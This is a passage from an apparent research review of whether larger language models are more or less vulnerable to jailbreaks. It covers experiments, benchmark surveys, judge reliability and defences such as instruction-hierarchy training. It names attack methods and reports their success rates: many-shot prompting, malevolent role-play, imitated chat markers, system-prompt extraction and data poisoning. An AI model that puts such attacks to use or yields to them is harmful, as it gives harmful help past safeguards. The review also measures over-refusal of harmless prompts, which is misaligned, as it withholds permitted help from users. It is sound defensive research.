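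Howe and colleagues ran one test on chat models, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. Among requests that a model had refused before the attack, the attack succeeded less often as model size increased. Without an attack, the smallest model refused about 56% of the harmful requests and the largest 98%. The team explains that these models had gone through safety training, from which larger models learn more per example. This is plausible given the results on adversarial training, but Qwen's developer carried out the safety training and may not have used the same training at every size.

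### Models that share their safety training

Chang and colleagues controlled the safety training themselves. They took nine models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. All nine were pretrained on the same dataset, with three separate runs at each of three sizes. They then gave each model the same safety training four times, changing only the order of the examples, which produced twelve models of each size.

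Every model then answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times. The prompts came from public collections, and each wrapped a harmful request in a jailbreak. An automated judge decided whether each answer was a refusal.

| Parameters | Answers that were not refusals | Prompts never refused | Prompts always refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 78.4% | 15.4% | 0% |
| 300 million | 70.3% | 13.4% | 0.7% |
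| 1 billion | 49.1% | 8.5% | 11.6% |

Larger models were less vulnerable, the opposite of what the argument about instruction following would lead us to expect. The researchers used the variation among their largest models, which have 1 billion parameters, to derive a formula for the standard error of an average. For three pretraining runs with four rounds of safety training each, the formula gives about 1.7 percentage points. The gaps between neighbouring sizes are 8 and 21 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation if smaller models vary about as much as the largest ones.

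The percentages themselves are less reliable because the judge often missed refusals. Across a larger set of 150 models with 1 billion parameters, its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, but an audit against human labels lowered this to 27.8%. If the judge missed more refusals in the clumsier prose of the smallest models, part of the trend would be measurement error. A response that isn't a refusal can also be useless to an attacker, and this is probably common at 150 million parameters.

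Part of the fall may come from models refusing anything suspicious more readily. The 1-billion-parameter models refused between 26% and 43% of the harmless prompts in the test, many of which resembled harmful ones. The safety training also included material from WildJailbreak, a collection that supplied about 2,000 of the jailbreak prompts. The team removed prompts that overlapped with the training data, but many of the remaining attacks were similar in type to those in the training. The study therefore shows that larger models benefited more from the same safety training when facing attacks like those it covered.

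The biggest limitation is the range of model sizes. In earlier experiments, models could avoid bias when instructed to at 3.8 billion parameters, and the largest model here has only about a quarter as many. As these models grow, they may get better at recognising harmful requests without yet following complex instructions well enough for an attacker to exploit. Vulnerability could therefore fall across these sizes and rise again in larger models, and the study could not detect that rise.

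### How much depends on the training run

Chang and colleagues tested whether models from two pretraining runs on the same data, given the same safety training, would fail on the same jailbreaks. Model size was not their main subject. For each pair of models, they correlated the rates of non-refusal prompt by prompt. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, and only slightly lower, 0.779, when the data also differed.

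Which jailbreaks work on a model depends heavily on chance differences between pretraining runs. When two models came from separate runs with the same data, the same attack template worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one run, the order reversed on the other run about a quarter of the time.

This is a problem for other comparisons of size, most of which have only one pretraining run per size. These include the comparison of Claude 2.0 models and the one by Howe and colleagues. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the difference between two sizes would have a standard error of about 5 points with a single model of each size, even averaged over thousands of prompts and many templates. A gap of 8 points could then plausibly be due to chance. Comparisons based on a single attack are even less reliable, because the larger model might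 be weak against that attack by chance. Large models may vary less between runs than these small ones, but finding out would take several expensive runs.

### One model stopped at different depths

Another way to hold training constant is to use parts of a single model. A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and each layer refines the result of the one before. Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, stopped two Llama models after 15, 18 or 21 of their 32 layers. At each stopping point, a small added module turned the unfinished result into text. The modules were trained to imitate the full model's output, and the original parameters stayed unchanged.

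The researchers ran one automated attack on 50 harmful requests from each of two benchmarks. It used the same method as the strongest attack in the study by Howe and colleagues.

| Model | Benchmark | Stopped after 15 layers | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | HarmBench | 4% | 28% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | AdvBench | 2% | 28% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | HarmBench | 36% | 44% |
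| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | AdvBench | 46% | 54% |

Ability also rose with depth in both models. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, Llama 3 went from 52% to 79% and Llama 2 from 63% to 76%. Najmuldeen and Mousavi suggest that the early part of Llama 3 is hard to jailbreak because it still has little ability to carry out tasks and follow instructions. The link between ability and vulnerability is much weaker in Llama 2, where the early part was already easy to attack despite being less capable.

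The difference for Llama 2 is four requests out of 50 on each benchmark, which could easily be chance. The difference for Llama 3 is 12 or 13 requests, which is less likely to be chance. But even in Llama 3, vulnerability did not track every kind of ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, doubled from 31% to 61% between layers 15 and 18, while attack success rose from 4% to 12% on one benchmark and fell from 2% to zero on the other. Between layer 21 and the final layer, the MMLU score barely changed, but attack success rose from 12% to 28% on both benchmarks.

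This result is the opposite of the chat test on Qwen2.5, where the same type of attack worked less well on larger models. The two are compatible because a larger chat model has had its own safety training and may have learned more from it, whereas an early stopping point has had none and only imitates the full model. The depth experiment therefore comes closer to showing what extra ability does when safety training does not grow with it. But half of a large model differs from a small model, and the researchers describe their findings as associations from a single attack.

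### People attacking models in 2022

The oldest of these comparisons used human attackers. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, asked 324 crowdworkers to talk to an AI assistant and get it to say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they were talking to. The models had 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

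- a plain language model with one example conversation;
- a model prompted with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a version of the prompted model that wrote 16 answers and showed the two that a scoring model rated least harmful;
- a model trained with RLHF to maximise the same kind of score.

The RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the scoring model's ratings, while the other three versions showed no trend. This measure favoured the RLHF models because they had been trained to maximise it, though the result is often cited as evidence that size helps. Larger RLHF models were also trained with larger scoring models. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size for any version. But these ratings were noisy, since people who reviewed the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

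The prompted models are more relevant to instruction-conditional harmlessness. In the company's earlier tests with fixed prompts, the 14 good examples in the models' prompt had made them less toxic, especially the largest ones. But the prompted models did no better than the plain ones against people who could adapt their attacks.

In informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues also got harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character, an important attack that the crowdworkers missed and that does not appear in the published data. This attack exploits the model's willingness to follow instructions, so the flat or falling trends may not hold for attacks of this kind, which matter most to the argument.

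### Examples that contradict what a model has learned

Many-shot jailbreaking depends on the examples in a prompt overriding what the model learned in training. Jerry Wei and colleagues tested whether this happens more readily in larger models, using a harmless task (*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, 2023). They gave models example film reviews with the labels reversed, so that positive reviews were marked "negative" and vice versa. A model that relied on its training would still label new reviews correctly, while one that followed the examples perfectly would score zero against the true labels.

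The cleanest comparison is between three versions of Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, which shared their data and training method. When the prompt contained 32 examples with reversed labels, small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings. Larger models followed the reversed labels, and PaLM's accuracy, measured against the usual meanings, fell as low as 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models also performed better when the labels were meaningless words, and they gained more from additional examples.

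These results support one premise of the argument, that larger models are more easily steered by examples. But following the reversed labels is arguably the right response, since only the examples define the task. The experiment measures a skill, and whether that skill becomes a weakness depends on what else the model has learned.

Jerry Wei and colleagues also tested Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM. It learned meaningless labels better than PaLM did, yet its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were reversed. Instruction tuning improved its ability to learn from examples but strengthened its existing associations even more. Arora and colleagues later found a similar pattern for harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning lowered the prior odds of harmful behaviour but made the model learn more efficiently from each shot.

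So a trend in pretrained models may not carry over to models with further training. Flan-PaLM had no safety training, but if safety training likewise strengthens existing associations, it could cancel the effect of size for short prompts, though perhaps not for long ones. Thirty-two examples is few compared with the hundreds that many-shot jailbreaking used to overcome the safety training of Claude 2.0.

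### Harmful examples in the training data

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models from eight families on data that contained a small share of harmful examples. Larger models generally also picked up harmful behaviour faster in this experiment. Gemma 2 was an exception. Its larger versions appeared less susceptible, but this may be because its smallest version was unusually vulnerable.

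One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, whatever the example teaches. That would also explain why larger classifiers needed fewer examples in adversarial training. Another is that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. To tell the two apart, Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether larger models also learn harmless behaviour faster, and by the same margin. If they do, the trend reflects a general ability to learn rather than a particular weakness in their safety training.

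Harmful fine-tuning changes the model's parameters and can erase its tendency to refuse in all later conversations. A jailbreak leaves the parameters and that tendency intact, which is why a written warning could restore Claude 2.0's refusals despite 205 harmful examples in the prompt. Anyone who can send a message can try a jailbreak, but poisoning requires control over some of the training data, which a developer can inspect before using it.

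## Surveys of released models, small and large

Most evidence about how a model's size affects its vulnerability to jailbreaks comes from surveys of models that companies have released. These surveys cover more attacks, more models and much larger models than the controlled experiments do. Their results conflict on whether larger models are harder to jailbreak, easier to jailbreak or no different.

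### Surveys that find little or no trend

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced the benchmark of that name and tested 18 attack methods on 33 models. To study the effect of size, it compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families, using four of the attacks. Attack success rates did not correlate with size within families, but they differed greatly between families. The paper concludes that training data and methods matter far more than size.

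An attack counted as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it failed, for example by writing code that didn't work. This rule kept models from looking safe only because they were incompetent. But requests for copyrighted text counted as successful only if the answer contained the actual text. These attacks succeeded more often on the largest models, probably because smaller ones could not reproduce the text.

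*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026; a different team from that of *DecodingTrust*) covers model sizes that *HarmBench* left out. The researchers tested 59 models from 15 families, ranging from 135 million to 5 billion parameters (an earlier version of the paper had 63 models). They put 70 harmful questions to each model in 12 ways, including asking directly. For 61% of the models, the average attack success rate was above 40%.

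They measured the effect of size with a rank correlation, which is +1 if every larger model is more vulnerable than every smaller one, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 if size and vulnerability are unrelated. The correlation for the average success rate was +0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. But for two attacks it was +0.44 and +0.50, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. Both attacks use an elaborate prompt that the model has to understand.

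The table compares small and large members of four model families. The models with 12 and 14 billion parameters are reference points and are not among the 59.

| Model | Parameters | Simply asking | First attack needing comprehension | Second attack needing comprehension | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 13% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 23% | 87% | 93% | 39% |
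| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 13% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 14% | 73% | 80% | 43% |
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 billion | 76% | 66% | 80% | 68% |
| StableLM 2 | 12 billion | 19% | 86% | 94% | 51% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 36% | 49% | 41% | 45% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 20% | 10% | 96% | 41% |

StableLM 2 behaves as the argument about instruction following predicts. The larger model answered a quarter as many plain requests as the smaller one, yet both attacks worked better on it. Qwen3 fits only half of the prediction, since its larger model resisted the first attack much better than its smaller one. Wang and colleagues attribute the positive correlations to the better instruction following and reasoning of larger models. That is plausible, but both abilities grew with size in the sample, so the survey can't separate their effects from those of anything else that grew with size.

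*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* covers seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each tested on 250 prompts. Here the correlation was −0.64, so the larger models tended to be safer. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), though, because with only seven models a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to reach the usual 5% level. The models also came from five companies, which trained them differently.

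### A steep fall under published jailbreak prompts

Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found a much stronger trend. Pal gave twelve models 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside jailbreak prompts that others had published. The table shows the two model families with several sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Plain request | Inside a jailbreak prompt | Odds multiplied by |
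|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 16.0% | 65.6% | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 10.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 3.4% | 17.4% | 6.0 |

The last column compares odds, meaning the probability of a harmful answer divided by the probability of a safe one. The largest Qwen model answered 1.8% of the plain requests, or odds of about 1 to 55. With the jailbreak prompts it answered 12.6%, or odds of about 1 to 7, so the prompts multiplied its odds by almost 8.

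The prompts multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 18 across all twelve models, and only the smallest Qwen model was above 11. The effect looks much less even in percentage points, with success rising by 59 points for the smallest Qwen model and 11 for the largest. This is partly because the same multiplication of the odds adds more points to a higher starting rate. For example, multiplying the odds by 10 turns 2% into 17%, and 12% into 58%.

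The multiplier still falls somewhat with size in both families. Pal shows that mistakes by the automated judge could account for most of the difference between small and large models. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, more than half of the largest Qwen model's recorded successes on plain requests would be errors. The model's true starting rate would then be lower and its multiplier higher. If the judge also missed a tenth of the harmful answers, the average multipliers for small and large models would be almost equal.

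In terms of the Bayesian formula, the larger models seem to have started with lower odds of a harmful answer, while the attack multiplied those odds by about the same factor at every size. This counts against the idea that larger models respond more strongly to an attacker's text, at least for fixed, public prompts.

Other models in the survey broke the trend. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers half as often as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (25% against 51%). Mixtral, with 47 billion parameters, gave harmful answers 41% of the time. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 13 billion in Mixtral's case. Its result is less surprising if only those are counted, but this means that a model's size can be measured in two ways. DeepSeek-V3, another mixture-of-experts model, has 671 billion parameters and did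 about as well as the largest Qwen model.

Pal suggests four reasons for the disagreement with *HarmBench*. Pal's attacks used fixed prompts rather than prompts optimised for each target, and many of the models were smaller. The Llama models came from two generations, and the settings for generating text varied. The smaller models can't be the whole explanation, because the attack success rate against Qwen2.5 fell from 51% to 13% between 7 and 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the range that *HarmBench* covered.

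### Families in which vulnerability rises or peaks

*SSP-Bench* (2026) reports that the two larger Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers more often than the two smaller ones. The rate was 6.2% of prompts at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The paper also notes that the larger models often opened with an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. In the published example, the smallest model refused outright, so its safe response was not merely a result of being unable to answer.

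*JailBound* (2026) also finds the highest success rate for Gemma at 12 billion parameters. It reports similar peaks for Qwen2.5 at 14 billion and Qwen3.5 at 9 billion, with lower rates in both smaller and larger models. Pal tested no Qwen2.5 model between 7 and 72 billion parameters and so would have missed a peak at 14 billion.

Three peaks in the middle are weaker evidence than they look. If each series had five sizes and size made no difference, the highest rate would fall on one of the three middle sizes 60% of the time in any one series, and 22% of the time in all three. Chang and colleagues showed how much models trained in the same way can differ by chance, and these surveys have only one model of each size.

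### When the attacker is also a model

Most surveys keep the attacks fixed and vary the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both, using language models as the attackers. They tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, up from 500 in an earlier version (*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*). They first fine-tuned the attackers to remove their refusals. Each attacker then tried to get the target to answer 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each, and they recorded the best result among four methods.

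The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets resisted better. For a typical target, the success rate followed

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and the gap is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's.

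If both models have the same score, the gap is zero and the logit of the success rate is −0.79, or a success rate of 31%. The best attacker in the study scored about 62%. Its gap would be 0.90 against a target that scored 40%, with an expected success rate of 68%, and −1.17 against a target that scored 84%, with an expected success rate of about 6%.

When fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets, the curve also closely predicted the success rates on reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, all of which were more capable than any attacker in the study.

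The three Llama 2 models and the first Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were much more robust than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the typical curve and suspect that they had unusually heavy safety training. Llama 2 was known for refusing harmless requests, and the Llama 3 model appears to have been trained against attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

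The formula describes capability rather than size, although larger models in a family usually score higher. It also doesn't show that capability by itself makes a model robust, since developers may put more effort into the safety of their best models. The team gave every target the same system prompt, which was written to make Llama 2 behave safely. A model that is better at following instructions should also follow this prompt better, so some of the decline may be due to instruction-conditional harmlessness helping the defender.

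Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that human attackers, whom they assume would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, will succeed less often as models become more capable than humans. There are reasons to doubt this forecast. As they acknowledge, people reuse what they discover on one request in later ones, whereas the attackers in their experiments started over with each request. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system it had tested.

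*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on the public competition behind the institute's R² of 0.097, also reports little or no consistent link between capability and robustness among individual models, and only limited progress over time. Reasoning before answering made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but made almost no difference to o3-mini.

### Whether the type of attack explains the disagreement

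Some attacks work only if the model understands a complicated prompt or learns from examples in it, while others have to persuade or confuse the model. If larger models are better at understanding but harder to fool, the first kind should work better on them and the second kind worse. GPT-4 was indeed more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo to encoded requests and less vulnerable to role play.

Several survey results fit this account. The two attacks with positive correlations in the survey of small models depend on comprehension, while the attacks by Panfilov and colleagues depend largely on persuasion. Small models also resisted harmful requests in languages that are rare in training data, because they barely understood those languages. In the MobiLlama family, an attack that builds up over a conversation succeeded less than 10% of the time, although the models answered more than half of the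 plain harmful requests. Wang and colleagues found that the models least affected by complex attacks gave answers that had little to do with the attacker's goal, which suggests that they had lost track of it.

*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) describes an attack that inserts harmful text into a model's reasoning. The smallest model in each family was the most robust to the attack and the most likely to continue with the original question as if the harmful text were not there.

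In the comparison of seven models, disguised requests worked about equally well at every size, succeeding 56% to 72% of the time. Requests with a hypothetical framing, which rely more on persuading the model than on testing its comprehension, succeeded on 82% of attempts on the Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but on 18% and 26% for the two models with 8 billion. These results are roughly what the account predicts, although the disguised requests rarely produced seriously harmful answers.

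Other results don't fit this explanation. Pal's prompts are meaningful text that a model has to understand, yet they worked far less often on larger models. Attacks with optimised strings confuse a model more than they instruct it, so under this explanation they should work less well on larger models. But Pal cites one such attack whose success rate rose from about 33% to 55% as model size increased from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, in models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a stronger one.

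*A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), the source of those figures, points to training as the reason. Many of DeepSeek's open models had little reinforcement learning for safety, whereas GPT models had more and lost less robustness as they got larger. In the experiment that stopped Llama models at different depths, ability without matching safety training was also associated with greater vulnerability in one of the two models.

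The evidence on learning from examples is also mixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 pretrained models on prompts containing corrupted examples. Models that could not learn the task even from clean examples had almost no tolerance for corruption. Among those that could, tolerance grew with capacity. This seems to contradict the finding that larger versions of PaLM followed reversed labels more readily, but both could be true. A strong learner might recover the right pattern when only some examples are wrong, yet follow the wrong pattern when every example shows it, as in many-shot jailbreaking.

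The type of attack explains only some of the disagreement. A better explanation may be that comprehension matters only until a model can follow the attack. One comprehension attack never worked on the Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters but worked 87% of the time on the one with 1 billion. Pal's prompts already succeeded 71% of the time on the smallest Qwen model, so better comprehension in larger models could add little to that rate, while more refusals could lower it. If so, vulnerability would rise with model size and then fall, peaking at a different size for each attack. Testing this would require running a single attack on models ranging from those too small to understand it up to the largest, all with the same safety training.

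### Differences in training and in how the models run

A single training step can affect a model's safety more than a large difference in size. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of MiniCPM with 2 billion parameters, one with an extra stage of direct preference optimisation. Attacks succeeded on average 42% of the time without that stage and 61% with it, and the share of plain harmful requests that the model answered rose from 19% to 46%. Most of the other pairs they compared differed in the same direction. Preference training evidently doesn't always make a model safer, perhaps because many of the preferences it teaches concern helpfulness.

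The amount of pretraining text also varied. Models trained on more text were better at refusing plain requests (a correlation of −0.49), but not at resisting the more advanced attacks. The results of a survey that compares a small model with a larger one may therefore reflect differences in their training data.

Pal also ran the small and large models differently. Those with fewer than 8 billion parameters ran on a free cloud computer, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. The larger ones ran on commercial services, which may add filters. Compression might weaken a small model's refusals, although Pal cites research in which the effect of 4-bit compression was usually mild. A filter would lower the jailbreak success rate only for the large models. Either effect would exaggerate how much safer the larger models are. Pal did not measure this by running one model both ways.

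The settings that control randomness in the output also differed, but they probably matter less. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried 49 combinations of settings on Llama 2, the success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest levels of randomness. The settings had a large effect only when an attacker could make many attempts and count the best one. Surveys that count the best of many attempts, like the one by Panfilov and colleagues, are therefore more sensitive to these settings than Pal's.

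### Mistakes in scoring

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's errors change a success rate:

recorded rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here s is the share of harmful answers that the judge recognises, and f is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose a small and a large model both give harmful answers 20% of the time, and s is 90% for both. If f is 30% for the small model's clumsy prose and 5% for the large model's, the recorded rates are 42% for the small model and 22% for the large one.

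Real judges make errors of this kind. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that, under attack, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Smaller models' answers were slightly harder to judge. One of the judges was the *HarmBench* classifier, which also scored the answers in the surveys by Wang and colleagues and by Panfilov and colleagues. However, the human labels cover only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful. This leaves out the obvious refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of the answers in many surveys, so the judges' overall error rates in the surveys are probably much lower.

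*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that purpose-built classifiers and general chat models err in opposite ways when judging whether a jailbreak succeeded. Success rates from surveys that use different kinds of judge are therefore not directly comparable.

In the comparison of seven models, a simple judge that looked for refusal phrases put the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 at 41%, while a chat model put it at 18%. The simple judge recognised only straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successful attacks. The chat model's scores have problems too, because it was Phi-4, the largest model in the survey, and so graded its own answers. It also rated most of the answers it counted as harmful only "partial". Counting only the answers it rated fully harmful changes the correlation between model size and attack success from −0.64 to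 about +0.3.

Pal's trend is too large for judge error to explain entirely. Suppose the smallest Qwen model's true attack success rate were 12%, the same as the largest one's recorded rate, and the judge recognised 90% of harmful answers. To produce the smallest model's recorded rate, the judge would have had to wrongly flag about two thirds of the harmless answers. That many false alarms would have put the judge's agreement with a human checker below a kappa of 0.1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. But when a person rechecked about 80 of that model's answers, agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.71. The exact size of the trend is still uncertain because agreement was lowest for the models with the highest success rates.

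The requests themselves can be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests in one published test set that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, and found that only one clearly did. On such requests, a model that recognises a harmless request and answers it would score worse than one that refuses anything suspicious.

### Answers too poor to be harmful

Pal separately counted replies that were neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. These made up 31% of the smallest Qwen model's replies to the jailbreak prompts and 1.4% of the largest model's. To see how much they could affect the success rates, Pal subtracted them all, as if the judge had wrongly counted every one as harmful.

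| Model | Parameters | Recorded success | After subtracting unclear replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 51.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 12.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 65.6% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 17.4% | 15.3% |

This assumption is deliberately harsh, and Pal is right that a gap between small and large models remains under it. But the difference between the two smaller Qwen models almost disappears. The rest of the trend lies between 7 and 72 billion parameters, where Pal also switched from compressed local models to hosted ones. For Llama, most of the remaining fall coincides with the same switch and with a change of generation. The survey therefore gives good evidence that the large hosted models were safer than the small local ones, but much weaker evidence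 that size was the reason.

Even a coherent harmful answer may be useless. Wang and colleagues found that many small models repeated themselves when an attack succeeded. In the Dolly family, about 80% of the text was repetition, compared with less than 5% in the two larger reference models. One TinyLlama model answered a request for ways to hurt people with variations on a single generic phrase. Counting such answers as successful attacks makes small models look more dangerous than they are, but if only useful answers count, a small model can look well defended when it is incompetent.

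Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5, the least capable of them, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance on five benchmarks, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks than on recall tasks. Even if a jailbreak succeeded equally often on both models, an attacker would get more useful help from Opus 4.6, because it is more capable to begin with and loses less of its ability.

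## Tests of defences, in experiments and in deployed systems

A defence against jailbreaks can lower the chance of a harmful answer before any attack, slow how quickly an attack raises that chance, or block the answer outside the model. Anil and colleagues' training against many-shot attacks lowered the initial chance (it raised the intercept) but did not slow the attack's effect (it did not reduce the exponent) or block answers outside the model.

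### Training that flattened the many-shot curve

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* reported in 2025 that training can reduce the exponent after all. The researchers changed both the input and the training of one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Chat models receive text with special markers that show whether the system, the user or the model wrote each part. Harmful examples are more effective when they carry the markers of real earlier replies. The company running the model can delete these markers from user input, so attackers have to imitate them.

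The researchers trained the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks with 8 to 65 shots, half with real markers and half with imitations. Each attack ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The other examples were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from harmless examples.

The table shows the share of answers to the longest attacks that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated appropriate. These attacks used 28 shots for the third set of harmful requests and 48 in the other tests.

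| Test | Original model | Markers deleted | Extra training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Deleting the markers was enough for the harmful requests but not for insults. Training worked for both.

This defence mainly made the attack improve more slowly as shots were added. On logarithmic scales, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers no longer fell with more shots on three of the four tests. On the first set of requests it still fell, but less steeply. With the markers deleted, training changed the slope from −0.022 to −0.013. Training changed the intercept much less, and on the insults test not at all.

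The researchers credit the imitation markers in their training data, without which the model did not generalise beyond the attacks it had trained on. Prompt length may also explain part of the difference from the earlier result, since Anil and colleagues tested on longer prompts than they had trained on and this study did not. The researchers kept prompts within 8,192 tokens, a small fraction of Llama 3.1's context window, and the flat curves may not continue in longer prompts. They extrapolate that the trained model would start to fail on the first set of requests at about 256 shots.

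The model did as well after the training as before on the one test of harmless in-context learning, in which it had to work out from examples alone that it should label each of 16 digits as even or odd. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked harmful, and its score on a general conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.85 to 7.73 out of 10. In long ordinary conversations, though, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the original model's reply better 53% of the time and the trained model's 22%.

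The study doesn't show whether the benefit grows with model size. The researchers suspect that deleting the markers worked partly because the model was too small to understand the imitations. A larger model might understand them, as with encoded requests. Deletion would then protect it less, and training would matter more.

### Ranking instructions by source

Training a model against one attack leaves it open to others. A more general approach is to teach it whose instructions take priority. For *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to fulfil all of it. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked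 one, or to refuse if that was impossible.

Robustness improved by up to 63%, with the largest gain against attempts to extract the system prompt. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had internalised the ranking. But they placed the test jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a model that simply followed the ranking would have obeyed them. The training must also have taught something else, perhaps a general wariness of text that looks like an attack. That would explain why the model more often refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

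Describing the ranking in the prompt works less well than training models to follow it. In the 2024 experiments, a system message that explained the ranking protected models much less than training did. *IHEval* (2025) found no noticeable improvement from such an explanation. *Control Illusion* (2025) reported that models did not reliably put the system's instruction first even when the prompt explicitly stated the priority.

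Later training methods made the reward harder to earn. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models reason about how system and user instructions relate before answering. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept rewriting its attacks in response to GPT-5-Mini's failures. The tasks were deliberately simple, such as never saying a given word, so that a short program could check each answer. Some tasks rewarded the model for fulfilling harmless requests that looked forbidden.

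Training raised the model's average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Paid attackers who could adapt their attempts succeeded in 36% of their assignments against the original model and 12% against the trained model. The latter rate fell to 7% when a second model checked the answers. But when the team used reinforcement learning to develop an attacker against the trained model, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily.

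The tasks with harmless requests were important for limiting wrongful refusals. Without them, the safety score rose slightly, from 95.7% to 97.4%, but the helpfulness score on the same safety tests fell from 77% to 61%. Even with them, the training reduced the share of ordinary chat answers that graders preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, from 71% to 66%.

Other models still vary widely. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations, which respected the ranking between 32.9% and 97.8% of the time. On average, models put the system above the user in 84.6% of conflicts, but the user above text returned by a tool in only 69.6%. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* shows that a model's reasoning can overlook an instruction or rank the instructions wrongly. Sometimes the reasoning is right but the answer doesn't follow it, so a better understanding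 of the ranking would not fix every failure.

### Reasoning over written rules

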